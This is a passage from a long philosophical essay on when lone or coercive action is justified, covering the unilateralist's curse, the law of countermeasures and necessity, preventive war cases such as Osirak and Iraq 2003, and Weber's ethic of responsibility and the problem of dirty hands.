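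Someone also has to decide who votes. If three actors can do something that millions of affected people oppose, polling only those three seems wrong. Some people may be unable to act only because they judged the project a bad idea and never built the means, so leaving them out biases the vote towards acting. A country that wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result has a weak claim to one. Bostrom and his co-authors leave these questions open, even though the choice of voters can reverse the result.

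### What other people's restraint is evidence of

Suppose Berg cannot ask her neighbours anything, but sees that none of them has treated the river. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay that applies a 1998 model of jury voting by the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, explains what she can infer. Her decision matters only if nobody else acts, so she should consider what would be true in that case. Suppose the chemical is as likely to be good as bad, and each household's impression is right 75% of the time. Berg's favourable impression alone makes it 75% likely that the chemical is good. But if the other four households all held back because their impressions were unfavourable, the probability falls to 1 in 28, so she should leave the river alone.

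But the others can reason this way too. If they all hold back whatever they privately think, their restraint is no evidence about the chemical, and Berg has only her own favourable impression, which is a reason to act. The essay resolves this with an equilibrium in which people with favourable impressions act only some of the time. With fifteen people whose impressions are 75% reliable, each person who favours the act should go ahead about 15% of the time. Without any consultation, a harmful act then happens about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own impression and less than 2% if they decide by majority vote.

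So Berg needs to know why her neighbours held back. Their restraint should weigh heavily with her if they tested the water, considered the chemical and rejected it, but very little if they had never heard of it or each assumed that someone else would deal with the river. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign for the welfare of AI systems, recommends asking whether others have already had the idea and, if so, why none of them has acted on it.

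People do not seem to make this correction well. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments, some with elected policymakers and doctors, on people who share a goal but have different information. In one game, a group opens box A unless at least one member imposes box B, and each member gets a private tip of known reliability about which box holds the prize. Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of that game, approximates the players' behaviour. In a group of three, players wanted about 76% confidence before imposing B, which is close to the best threshold. In a group of fifty, they wanted only about 77%, although the best threshold is about 97%. These figures come from curves fitted to the data, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

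Bidding experiments by the economists Charles Holt and Roger Sherman, which *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reanalyses, found that people bid too much in some cases and too little in others. Bidders who should have offered about 3.00 offered 3.78 on average in one design, and those who should have offered about 1.00 offered 0.74 in another. Firms bidding in federal auctions have done much better, according to a study cited in the essay on rational unilateralists. But those firms bid often and learn from their losses, while someone deciding whether to break a deadlock may face the choice only once.

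### Was lone action mostly good?

Bostrom and his co-authors doubt that history supports their principle. Much of what people now call progress came from dissenters whom most of their contemporaries opposed. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, though most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. The earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013), adds the example of Galileo, who perhaps ought to have obeyed the Church under their principle, and admits that this implication is embarrassing.

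They reply that lone successes may simply be easier to remember than lone failures, or that people may have been so deferential in the past that the curse helped by offsetting that deference. The 2013 version also suggests that many separate decisions to act could have amounted to one large bet on science, which was unwise but happened to pay off. If past gains were luck, people should adopt the principle now. But if the curse was offsetting too much deference, adopting the principle while that deference persists could make things worse.

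Critics say that people still face pressures against acting alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* lists several, including tribal loyalty, the punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. It argues that opponents of an act should point to its specific harms instead of appealing to a general rule. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may already conform by instinct to about the right degree, so that a conscious principle would make them conform too much.

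The first essay's examples, which include Harriet Tubman leading people out of slavery and Oskar Schindler protecting Jews from the Nazis, are weaker than they look. The curse applies to people who share aims and whose judgments differ only by random error, and slaveholders and Nazis did not share the rescuers' aims. The examples do show how easily someone could misuse the principle by counting the opinions of people who profit from a wrong as evidence that it should continue.

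In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks institutions already deal with much of the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. An entrepreneur may be right to try an idea that most people think worthless, since society gains from many attempts even if most fail. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such safeguards are missing, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI belongs to all three groups. Whether safeguards exist seems a better guide than the historical record as a whole. But before relying on later safeguards, an actor should check that someone can catch the mistake in time.

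### Shared errors and conflicting aims

The 58% figure assumes that the households' errors are independent. If they all rely on the same faulty water test, their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of five wrongly acts falls to about 41%, but the chance that a majority wrongly votes to act rises from 3% to about 11%. If the errors are identical, both chances are 16%, because the five households have no more information than one.

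The number of people who hold a view can therefore mislead in either direction. A commenter on the essay in defence of lone action imagines a population in which 90% take their opinions from one guru. Acting with that majority looks cooperative but follows one person's judgement. The other 10% may have reached their view separately. NATO's nineteen governments in 1999 shared intelligence and an interest in the alliance's credibility, so they were far from nineteen independent judges of whether bombing would help. The votes of the seven Security Council members outside NATO that opposed stopping the bombing were better evidence that it would, though governments vote for many reasons.

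The wrong kind of conformity can also easily destroy independence. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023), which models how scientists influence one another, finds that conformity has complicated effects on a community's beliefs and can make them worse. This is a good reason to distinguish deferring in action from deferring in thought. If Berg's neighbours adjust their opinions to match each other before they vote, the vote loses most of its value.

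Conflicting aims are harder to handle. If Ames opposes the chemical because it would corrode his vats, his opposition may deserve some weight as a claim about his property, but it is hardly evidence that the chemical is bad for the river. Berg may sincerely believe that she cares only about the water when she also wants to see Ames humbled. The principle can even help bad groups. The 2013 paper describes imaginary mafia bosses who think they serve the common good and who keep their cartel together by deferring to each other, when everyone else would be better off if one of them left.

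Ellsberg's case raises the same difficulty. Many of the people cleared to read the papers had worked on the policy that the papers exposed. A vote that included the wider public might have favoured the leak, but the public could not judge papers it had not seen. The 2013 paper suggests that an insider can imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew what he knows. He could easily imagine voters who agree with him, though deciding whose opinions count before guessing what they are would make this harder.

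### After talks or a vote have failed

Suppose the households share their evidence and vote four to one against the chemical, with only Berg in favour. The procedure has worked, and under the principle she should comply. Her neighbours' votes are also stronger evidence that she is wrong than their silence would have been, because they voted after hearing her reasons.

If four of the five vote in favour and Ames vetoes, his veto deserves little weight as evidence, provided the four judged independently. Going ahead would not be an instance of the curse. The four might still have no right to override him, because a rule for avoiding error does not settle who has authority over the river. Kant's objection would apply even if they were certain to be right.

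When there is no time to vote, or nobody to organise it, Berg can still use a higher threshold and imagine how a vote would go. She can also refuse to act unless one other household has looked at the evidence separately and agrees. In the example, requiring two households to agree cuts the risk from 58% to 18%, which is most of the reduction a majority vote would achieve. The second household has to be free to say no, so a friend who always sides with Berg would not count.

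The hardest case is when others ignore the principle, which Bostrom and his co-authors define by what would happen if everyone followed it. If the other four households keep acting on their own estimates, Berg's restraint still lowers the chance of a harmful act, but only from 58% to 50%. She may object that her restraint is pointless because somebody else will use the chemical anyway, but whenever she wrongly favours using it, there is about an even chance that nobody else would have done so, and in those cases her restraint prevents the harm.

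## Necessity, last resort, proportionality and prevention

Suppose Berg has done what she can to guard against her own mistakes. She has tested the water ten times, and three neighbours have separately reached the same conclusion. Ames is still emptying his vats. Berg has good reason to think that someone would be justified in making him stop, but she does not yet know how hard she may press him, how soon, or who may be made to bear the burden.

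Philosophers and lawyers usually judge whether coercion is justified by four conditions: necessity, proportionality, liability and last resort. People confuse these conditions because a plain case of self-defence meets all four, but other cases meet one and fail another.

### Necessity, proportionality and liability

Force is necessary when no less harmful means would avert the threat about as well. It is proportionate when the harm it does is not excessive compared with the harm it averts. In *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?*, a conversation with Gildea, the philosopher David Rodin illustrates the difference with two cases. In one, a slow man threatens your life and you could easily outrun him. Killing him would be proportionate but unnecessary, so you should run. In the other, a man is about to slap you, and you can prevent it only by shooting him. Shooting him is necessary to avoid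 the slap but far out of proportion to it, so you have to put up with being slapped.

Narrow proportionality compares the harm to an attacker with the harm he threatens, while wide proportionality compares the harm to bystanders with the good achieved. If Berg blocks Ames's waste pipe and floods his yard, she may well meet the narrow requirement, but she may fail the wide one if the water also ruins the cottages where his workers live.

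The two tests treat Ames and his workers differently because he is liable to some harm and they are not. People are liable when they have lost part of their claim not to be harmed through their own conduct. Traditional just war theory holds that soldiers are liable because they pose a threat. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, McMahan rejects this and argues that liability depends on moral responsibility for an unjust threat. On his view, a soldier who fights off an unjust invasion poses a threat but has lost no rights. Liability also comes in degrees, so Ames may have lost his claim to uninterrupted trade through his conduct but not his claim to keep his house.

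### Why last resort cannot mean trying everything

An actor has reached the last resort once she has tried every less harmful course with a reasonable chance of success, or shown it to be futile. The political theorist Michael Walzer has pointed out that nobody ever literally reaches a last resort, because one can always do something else or do the same thing again. Without the words "reasonable chance", then, Ames could hold off any action forever, while the cattle went on drinking, by agreeing to a fourth meeting with Berg, then a fifth, and so on.

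A nonviolent measure can do more harm than a violent one. A long embargo can kill more people than a short fight, and it kills the poor and the sick first. An actor who insists on an embargo because it seems gentler may therefore do more harm than one who skips it.

Last resort differs from necessity in two ways. First, it can require Berg to try a less effective alternative before using force. Suppose that chaining the gate has a 90% chance of stopping Ames and complaining to his customers has a 40% chance. Chaining the gate is necessary, because a complaint would not work nearly as well. But it is not a last resort, because 40% is a reasonable chance and Berg can still chain the gate if the complaint fails. Second, last resort depends on what Berg has already tried, while necessity depends on what would work now. Suppose Ames refused her money in the spring, but by autumn he has a loan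 to repay and would take it. Berg has already tried offering him money, but force is now unnecessary because he would accept.

Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, would drop the last resort condition altogether. In one of his examples, a neighbour who is set on killing you will receive a devastating weapon in a week, but you will lose the ability to stop him tomorrow. He argues that you may act today, even though the danger doesn't begin until next week. The example shows that last resort shouldn't require waiting until the last moment before the danger begins, but it doesn't settle whether something milder would work, and Dipert himself assumes that all reasonable peaceful options have run out. The condition is also worth keeping for a practical reason, which is that Berg can rarely know that a milder course would fail until she tries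 it, and a failed attempt leaves a record that other people can check.

An actor also has a weak claim to have run out of milder alternatives if it discarded one itself. Rodin argues that the war the United States began against Iran in 2026 was unnecessary, because an earlier agreement had limited Iran's enrichment of uranium and let inspectors in. Even if that agreement was no longer available in 2026, the United States had itself withdrawn from it in 2018.

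### Countermeasures, a code for coercion without force

The UN General Assembly's *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2002) sets out in some detail how a state may coerce another after cooperation fails. It is the official text of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished in 2001. The Assembly took note of the articles but did not make them a treaty. Articles 49 to 54 cover countermeasures, which are non-forcible and would normally be unlawful, but which an injured state may use to press a wrongdoing state to comply with its obligations. Acts that are merely unfriendly, such as ending voluntary aid, are called retorsion and are already lawful.

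A state that wants to take a countermeasure has to proceed roughly as follows:

1. It establishes that another state has broken an obligation and injured it.
2. It calls on that state to stop and to repair the damage.
3. It announces the countermeasure and offers to negotiate, though it may first take urgent steps to preserve its rights.
4. It suspends one or more of its own obligations to the wrongdoer. It may not use or threaten force, violate fundamental human rights, take reprisals that humanitarian law forbids, or break a peremptory norm, meaning a rule that no state may set aside even by treaty. It must still respect diplomats and embassies, and follow any procedure for settling disputes that binds both states.
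5. It keeps the measure commensurate with the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.
6. It suspends the measure if the wrong has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, unless the wrongdoer is not taking part in good faith.
7. It ends the measure as soon as the wrongdoer has met its obligations, including any duty to repair the damage.

In a draft commentary on the articles, the International Law Commission (2001) explains that a countermeasure is meant to induce the wrongdoer to meet its obligations again, not to punish it. Most of the other limits follow from this aim. Irreparable damage does not serve it, and nothing justifies continuing once the wrongdoer has complied. The Commission admits that the effects of a countermeasure cannot always be reversed. For example, a state that withheld a warning of some activity cannot usefully give it after the activity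 has taken place.

Berg's plan to chain the gate does badly under these rules. A chain is easy to remove, but Ames's customers have their own right to use the lane, and a countermeasure does not excuse breaching the rights of third parties. If the customers used the lane only with Ames's permission, they would have no complaint, just as companies have none when they lose business because a state suspends a trade agreement. Berg would do better to withhold the rent she owes Ames for a field.

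The rules also place the risk of error on a state that acts on its own assessment of who is in the wrong. If the state is mistaken, it becomes a wrongdoer itself, however careful it was. Nozick's standard depends instead on how well the enforcer investigated. If Berg withholds the rent after ten water tests and Ames turns out to be innocent, Berg is still liable under the Commission's rule. The Commission's rule seems right for deciding who pays, and Nozick's for deciding whether to act, since nobody can know the outcome beforehand.

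A state's response to a real wrong can be unlawful if it is disproportionate, even if the state tried to talk first. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary abandoned its part of the work in 1989, and in 1992 Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river into a canal on its own side. The International Court of Justice found in 1997 that Hungary had broken the treaty and that Czechoslovakia had repeatedly asked it to resume work. But the court held that the diversion was unlawful because taking nearly all of a shared river was out of proportion to the injury.

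A commensurate response need not match the original breach, however. In the late 1970s France would not let an American airline switch aircraft in London on flights from the West Coast, and the United States responded by ordering Air France to stop all flights to Los Angeles. An arbitral tribunal accepted the response as proportionate. The Commission also declined to limit injured states to repaying a breach in kind. Under such a limit, a state could benefit from committing outrages that its victim could not decently commit in return.

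The Commission concedes that countermeasures are open to abuse and that inequality between states makes this worse. A large economy that suspends a trade agreement can ruin a small one, which can do little in return. The rules restrain the strong state but give the weak one no more power unless other states may help it. Article 54 preserves the right of other states to take "lawful measures" when a state breaks an obligation owed to everyone, but does not say whether these include countermeasures. Locke would have let third parties help with enforcement, but the Commission found the practice too controversial and too new to settle.

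A binding procedure takes priority over these rules while it works. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, need its authorisation before they retaliate over a breach of its agreements. From December 2019 its appeals body could no longer hear cases, because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members, so a losing government could stall by appealing. The European Union responded in 2021 by allowing itself to retaliate when a first-level panel had ruled in its favour and the other side had appealed to the defunct body and refused arbitration. This replaces only the stage that failed, since the panel still decides who was in the wrong.

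### The plea of necessity

A state cannot take countermeasures against a state that has done nothing wrong, but Article 25 allows a narrow plea of necessity. The state invoking it may break an obligation only if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and only if the breach does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community. That state cannot use the plea if the obligation rules it out or if the state helped cause the situation.

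This is stricter than necessity in the moral sense. "The only way" rules out an act if a slower or more expensive course would also have protected the interest, whereas the moral condition compares the harm that different means would do. In a standard illustration from 1967, the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall outside British waters and began to leak oil. After failing to salvage the ship, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil, and no state protested.

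Hungary pleaded necessity in the Danube case, arguing that the dams threatened its drinking water and wildlife. The Court rejected the plea because Hungary had not established the danger well enough, could have dealt with it by other means, and had contributed to the situation. But the Court added that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. An actor who fears a slow disaster can therefore plead necessity in principle, but must prove much more than that the disaster is possible.

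A successful plea does not cancel the obligation. The state must resume compliance when the peril passes, and Article 27 leaves open whether it owes compensation for the damage. Compensation seems fair when the state that suffered the loss did nothing to deserve it.

### Force under the UN Charter

Countermeasures may not include force, and necessity cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm. Most lawyers count the ban on aggression as such a norm. The lawfulness of force therefore depends on the UN Charter. Article 2(4) generally bans both the threat and the use of force, though a state may use force on another's territory with that state's consent. Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

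Lawyers disagree about whether a state must wait until it is attacked before using force in self-defence. Some read "occurs" in Article 51 of the UN Charter literally, while others hold that the Charter left intact an older right to respond to an imminent attack. McMahan reports that force against a more distant threat is uncontroversially illegal. Dipert disputes this, noting that the Charter never calls Article 51 the only exception to its ban on force and that its drafters seem to have left some ambiguities on purpose. But when a law lists exceptions to a general ban, its silence about a further exception usually counts against that exception. Dipert's better point is that legality does not settle morality, as the Commission on Kosovo also thought.

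### "Unwilling or unable"

Article 51 is harder to apply when the attackers are an armed group in a country whose government did not send them. Several states claim that they may strike the group there without that government's consent if it is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, following the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, traces this doctrine to the law of neutrality, under which a neutral country must keep either side in a war from using its territory as a base. If it does not, the other side may act there. That law concerned wars between states, so it supports strikes on armed groups only by analogy.

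State practice is divided. A 2016 survey by Deeks and Elena Chachko, which Terranova summarises, counted ten states that had explicitly endorsed the doctrine, including the United States, Britain, Turkey and Israel, and three that had done so by implication. Syria, Cuba, Venezuela and Ecuador rejected it when a US-led coalition bombed Islamic State in Syria. Russia used the doctrine's language in 2002 about Chechen fighters in Georgia, but in 2014 it called strikes without consent or Security Council approval unlawful. Belgium made the narrower claim that Syria no longer had effective control of the land where Islamic State was, which is easier for outsiders to check than a government's willingness to act.

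The two halves of the doctrine have different moral grounds. A government that shelters attackers shares responsibility for what they do, so it has some liability. A government that is too poor or too weak to stop them may have done nothing wrong. If a stranger fires at Berg's house from Ames's woods and Ames cannot get him to leave, Berg may perhaps go in after the stranger, but she has no complaint against Ames and should pay for any damage she does to his fences. This case is much closer to the plea of necessity than to a countermeasure.

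Critics mainly object that the state that wants to strike also decides whether the other state is unwilling or unable, and nobody has to verify this. Terranova would remove "unable" from the doctrine because it exposes the poorest countries to attack for lacking resources, and she expects AI-enabled weapons to widen the gap in resources. But removing it would leave a victim defenceless against a group that nobody controls. It might be better to keep "unable" but require the victim to offer help first and limit any strike to the group itself.

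### Striking before the attack

The standard test for striking first comes from one of the oldest cases behind this doctrine. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and seized the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels against British rule in Canada. They set it on fire and sent it towards the falls, and an American died in the raid. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, said Britain had to show that it had faced a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that it had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. The British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the standard and argued that the raid met it, because protests had achieved nothing and an American militia regiment had looked on while the rebels fired.

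Webster's test permits at most pre-emptive force, which is used against an imminent attack. Rodin compares it to stopping a raised fist before it lands. Preventive force is used against a threat that is neither present nor imminent. The American *National Security Strategy* of 2002 proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction, and to act even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. McMahan and many lawyers think this abandoned the idea of imminence while keeping the name.

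All defence is preventive, since one can only defend against harm that has not happened yet, so it is not obvious why imminence should matter in itself. McMahan imagines that you are about to be temporarily paralysed and that an enemy has written detailed plans to kill you while you are helpless. The police do not believe you, and you have nowhere else to go. The attack is days away, but McMahan thinks it is permissible to kill the enemy now if nothing else would save you. If so, imminence would be useful as evidence that an attack is likely and that no other remedy is left, and other strong evidence could replace it.

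The main objection to prevention is that it can target people who have done nothing to lose their rights. McMahan describes a five-year-old boy with a rare combination of genes whose carriers have a more than 99% chance of becoming serial killers. Perhaps others may confine him for life, but they would be overriding his rights, since he has committed no crime. They would owe him as normal and happy a life as confinement allows, which nobody owes a convicted murderer. Rodin argues similarly that people begin with equal rights against each other, and that force is defensive only when it responds to a wrongful act that upsets this balance. In his example, a jealous husband leafing through some papers is about to find proof of his wife's affair. Even if her lover is nearly certain that the husband will then try to kill him, the lover may not kill the husband while he is only reading.

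McMahan accepts the objection for the boy but not for everyone who has yet to attack. He distinguishes three kinds of case:

- An earlier offence can create liability. A violent man holds his wife captive and threatens her life, but will leave in two days for a year abroad. Two days' captivity would not justify killing him. The captivity and the threat to her life together might.
- Planning can create liability, as with the enemy who wrote down how he would kill the paralysed patient.
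- A settled intention may be enough on its own, if the enemy has made no preparations but has firmly decided to kill.

Rodin would reject the third case, since he requires some act that starts the wrong. The second case raises what he calls the conspiracy paradox. If hostile intention and preparation make a state liable to attack, then a state that announces a policy of preventive war and prepares for it is also liable, and its enemy could strike first on the same grounds. Saying that one side is in the right does not help much, because each side believes this of itself.

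The paradox is a serious problem when two rivals arm because they fear each other. It is weaker when only one of them would attack whatever the other did, as when state A would drop its plans if state B gave up a weapon, but B would attack A anyway. Outsiders can sometimes tell these cases apart by offering each side assurances and seeing which accepts.

Even if a government's leaders are liable, a war mostly kills other people. When a war of aggression is still only a plan, the soldiers who would fight it may know nothing about it, and some will have left the army before it begins. McMahan considers whether enlisting makes them liable, and concludes that conscripts, at least, would bear very little liability. So preventive war nearly always means deliberately attacking people who have done little or nothing to lose their rights. He thinks such a war can be justified in principle, but only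 to prevent a disaster, and hardly ever in practice.

### The size of the threat

Dipert gives more weight to the disaster, arguing that a nation need not absorb a devastating first strike merely because it cannot tell when the strike will come. It may attack first if it has strong, objective grounds for believing that the threat to its existence is substantial, that an unjust attack will come, and that waiting would seriously increase the danger. The case for attacking first grows stronger with the probability of attack, the harm it would do and the danger added by waiting, but each of the three must also exceed a minimum.

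Those minimums are essential. Without them, a 1% chance of an attack that would kill a million people counts as 10,000 expected deaths, so a strike that killed 5,000 would seem justified. Most large states have at least one rival that someone could say poses such a risk. The calculation also omits the chance that the strike will fail or start the war it was meant to prevent. A very large threat can justify acting on somewhat weaker evidence, but not on almost no evidence.

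Dipert tried to estimate how much evidence is enough for a preventive attack, using computer simulations of repeated conflict between two players. Some strategies only retaliated, apart from occasional random outbreaks of war. Others also attacked when the opponent seemed about to, and 1% to 20% of these preventive attacks were mistaken. The preventive strategies often did better, and with some settings they reduced total destruction. But total destruction rose when much more than about 10% of preventive attacks were mistaken. Dipert takes this as a hint that a state should be about 90% accurate, but warns that the figure depends heavily on the payoffs he assumed. It is at most a hint, because the simulated players could fight thousands of rounds and a country that starts a nuclear war by mistake may not get a second.

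### False alarms

Being right in 90% of attacks is much harder than having a detector that is 90% reliable. Suppose intelligence agencies watch 100 suspected weapons programmes, 10 of which are dangerous. They catch 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. They would then flag nine dangerous programmes and nine harmless ones, so if a state attacked every flagged programme, half of its attacks would hit harmless ones.

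| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

Half of the 18 programmes they flag are harmless, so a government that struck all of them would be wrong nine times, far more often than Dipert's ceiling allows. The harmless share would be larger if dangerous programmes were rarer. If only one programme in a hundred were dangerous, about eleven of every twelve flagged would be harmless.

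The government could meet the ceiling by cutting false alarms from 10% to about 1%. Alternatively, it could require a second, equally good detector to raise the alarm as well. The second detector would have to be fully independent, because it adds nothing if it relies on the same informant as the first. Of the programmes flagged by both detectors, 90% would be dangerous, but requiring both would catch only 81% of the dangerous programmes.

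An alarm that is right half the time is an excellent reason to send inspectors, prepare defences or impose a reversible countermeasure, because a mistake would do little harm and later evidence could correct it. It is a poor reason to kill people, and the same reasoning about false alarms would apply to a strike on a suspected AI facility. Some writers would let states act preventively only after an outside body had reviewed their evidence.

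### Osirak, 1981

Defenders of preventive force most often cite Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. France was building the reactor near Baghdad, and Israel feared that Iraq, with which it was formally at war, would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Israel had pressed France to stop, and in 1979 saboteurs, whom many believe were Israeli agents, had damaged the reactor's core in a French port. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor. They struck before it started up because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

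McMahan thinks there is a very strong case that the raid was legitimate. He compares it to the patient's killing of the enemy who has planned his murder, and stresses that nobody died. In fact, the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. That is still very few deaths compared with those from a nuclear attack, so the raid could be proportionate, but McMahan now has to ask whether those eleven people were liable, and the technician surely was not. Dipert's verdict depends on how likely Iraq was to launch an unjust nuclear attack and how much more dangerous a later raid would have been.

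The later history weakens the case. Drawing on Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that Iraq had been drifting towards the option of a bomb but had no organised weapons programme when Israel struck. The raid prompted Iraq to start one, and it turned to enriching uranium in secret, with far more staff and money. Ten years later, it was close to being able to build a weapon. Only its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the effort.

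Defenders can reply that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult path, and Braut-Hegghammer agrees that it did. Without the raid, Saddam Hussein might have started a weapons programme anyway, with a working reactor to help him. But French technicians and international inspectors would have been at that reactor, whereas nobody outside Iraq was watching the secret programme. The raid destroyed the reactor, but it also left outsiders much less able to see what Iraq was doing and probably strengthened Saddam's intention to build a weapon. It is therefore much less clear than it seemed in 1981 that the raid was necessary.

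### Iraq, 2003

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, mainly on the ground that it had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. UN inspectors had returned the previous November and carried out several hundred inspections without finding such weapons. Two weeks before the invasion, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. After the invasion, an American-led survey group searched the country for more than a year, found no stockpiles, and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

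The invaders were wrong, but their beliefs could still have been reasonable. Dipert thinks they could reasonably have been confident about chemical weapons, though he doubts that these were a grave enough threat, and he thinks the evidence on nuclear and biological weapons was almost certainly too weak. McMahan sees no good reason to have believed in any of them. Official inquiries came closer to McMahan on how the governments used the evidence. A United States Senate committee reported in 2004 that most of the main judgements in the key intelligence estimate either overstated the underlying reports or were not supported by them. The British inquiry under Sir John Chilcot found in 2016 that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. It also concluded that the invasion was not a last resort, because inspections and containment could have continued.

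Shared error played a large part in this. Much of the case about mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi informant in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. Dipert sensibly proposes that failing to persuade like-minded countries with their own intelligence services is strong evidence against a planned war. But he thinks the support of Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland was probably enough to meet this test in 2003. Britain shared a great deal of intelligence with the United States, and all four governments had reasons to please Washington, so their judgments were hardly independent. The inspectors were better placed to find out whether Iraq had banned weapons, and they had far less stake in the answer.

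Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, and its evasions led governments and many other people, including some who opposed the war, to believe that it still had weapons. But a regime without weapons might have behaved in much the same way, to avoid looking weak to Iran or to hide other secrets. Searching the suspected sites could therefore show whether Iraq had weapons in a way that its evasions could not. On 7 March 2003, thirteen days before the invasion began, Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, told the Security Council that the main remaining disarmament tasks would take months.

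## The ethic of responsibility

Suppose an official has checked her evidence and tried every milder course, and can now prevent a disaster only by doing something she would normally call wrong. Her action may pass the tests of necessity and proportionality, but those tests don't settle what she has to answer for afterwards. The sociologist Max Weber took up that problem in *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture he gave to students in Munich in January 1919. Germany had lost the First World War two months earlier and was in the middle of a revolution. Weber had little patience with people who defended themselves by pointing to their pure intentions.

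### Weber's two ethics

Someone who follows what Weber called the ethic of conviction (usually translated into English as the "ethic of ultimate ends") does what is right and leaves the outcome to God. Someone who follows the ethic of responsibility has to "give an account of the foreseeable results of one's action". Weber's example of conviction is a syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist. Even if you prove to him that his actions will strengthen the reactionaries and deepen the oppression of the workers, he will not care, because he acts to keep the flame of protest alive. If things go badly, he blames the world or other people's stupidity. A responsible politician may not shift the blame in this way. He has no right to assume that people are good, so he has to allow for their ordinary failings, which surely include cheating on agreements.

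Weber thought the two ethics clash most sharply in politics because its decisive means is violence. The Sermon on the Mount forbids resisting evil by force, while a politician who fails to resist it is partly responsible if it wins. Weber respected people who lived entirely by the Sermon, as St Francis did, but he despised those who preached love against violence and then called for one last act of violence to end all violence. He compared them to officers who told their soldiers before every offensive that it would be the last.

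Anyone who uses violence also loses some control over the result. A leader who wants to impose justice by force needs followers, and he has to reward them with revenge, loot, power or the pleasure of feeling righteous. The result then depends on their motives as much as on his. The foreseeable results of using force therefore include its effects on his own side.

### Why Weber was not a plain consequentialist

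Weber said in the lecture that no ethics in the world can establish when, or how far, a good end justifies dangerous means. He was therefore not simply choosing results over principles, as a consequentialist would. Consequentialists think the right act is whichever has the best outcome, so they claim to settle that question by comparing outcomes. Weber also denied that anyone can prescribe which of the two ethics a person should follow, and he treated the cause a politician serves as a matter of faith.

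The ethic of responsibility is mainly a rule about who must answer for the results of a decision. A politician who refuses to do something terrible, knowing that people will die as a result, can satisfy it if he accepts responsibility for those deaths. A consequentialist would say he still chose wrongly.

Near the end of the lecture, Weber describes a mature person who feels responsible for consequences "with heart and soul" and at some point says, in words traditionally attributed to Luther, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Weber found this deeply moving. He concluded that the two ethics are "supplements", and that only someone with both has a calling for politics. So a responsible politician also has things he will not do. Weber did not say where those limits lie or how to look for them.

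### Dirty hands

Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, asked what remains when a politician rightly crosses such a line. He took the problem's name, "dirty hands", from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* traces the tradition back to Machiavelli.

In Walzer's best-known case, a politician wins office by promising to end a colonial war. He flies out to negotiate and finds the capital in the middle of a bombing campaign. His forces have captured a rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where several bombs will go off within the next day. The politician believes torture is always wrong, but he orders it anyway. Walzer thinks he may be doing the right thing but is also guilty of a moral crime. The politician should believe he has done wrong, unlike St Augustine's soldier, who was sad about killing in a just war but did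 not think he had done wrong.

The case is a poor guide to policy, since real officials seldom know that a prisoner has the information or that torture will extract it. It does isolate the philosophical problem, and many philosophers have thought that Walzer's answer is incoherent:

1. If an act is right on balance, the agent ought to do it.
2. Nobody can be guilty of doing what he ought to do.
3. So nobody can be guilty of an act that is right on balance.

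On this view the politician's guilt is a mistake, though perhaps a useful one. Moral rules summarise what has usually worked, and people who feel bad about breaking them will break them less often. Walzer replies that a politician who believed this would stop feeling guilty, because he would have no reason to think he was guilty. The theory also implies that innocent people should suffer for the general good.

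He adds a comparison with firing squads, in which some of the men get blanks so that none of them knows whether he fired a fatal shot. This is a kindness to men who think the execution is just. But if a man believes the prisoner is innocent and shoots anyway for some overriding reason, the blanks should not comfort him, and if they do, he never took his belief seriously.

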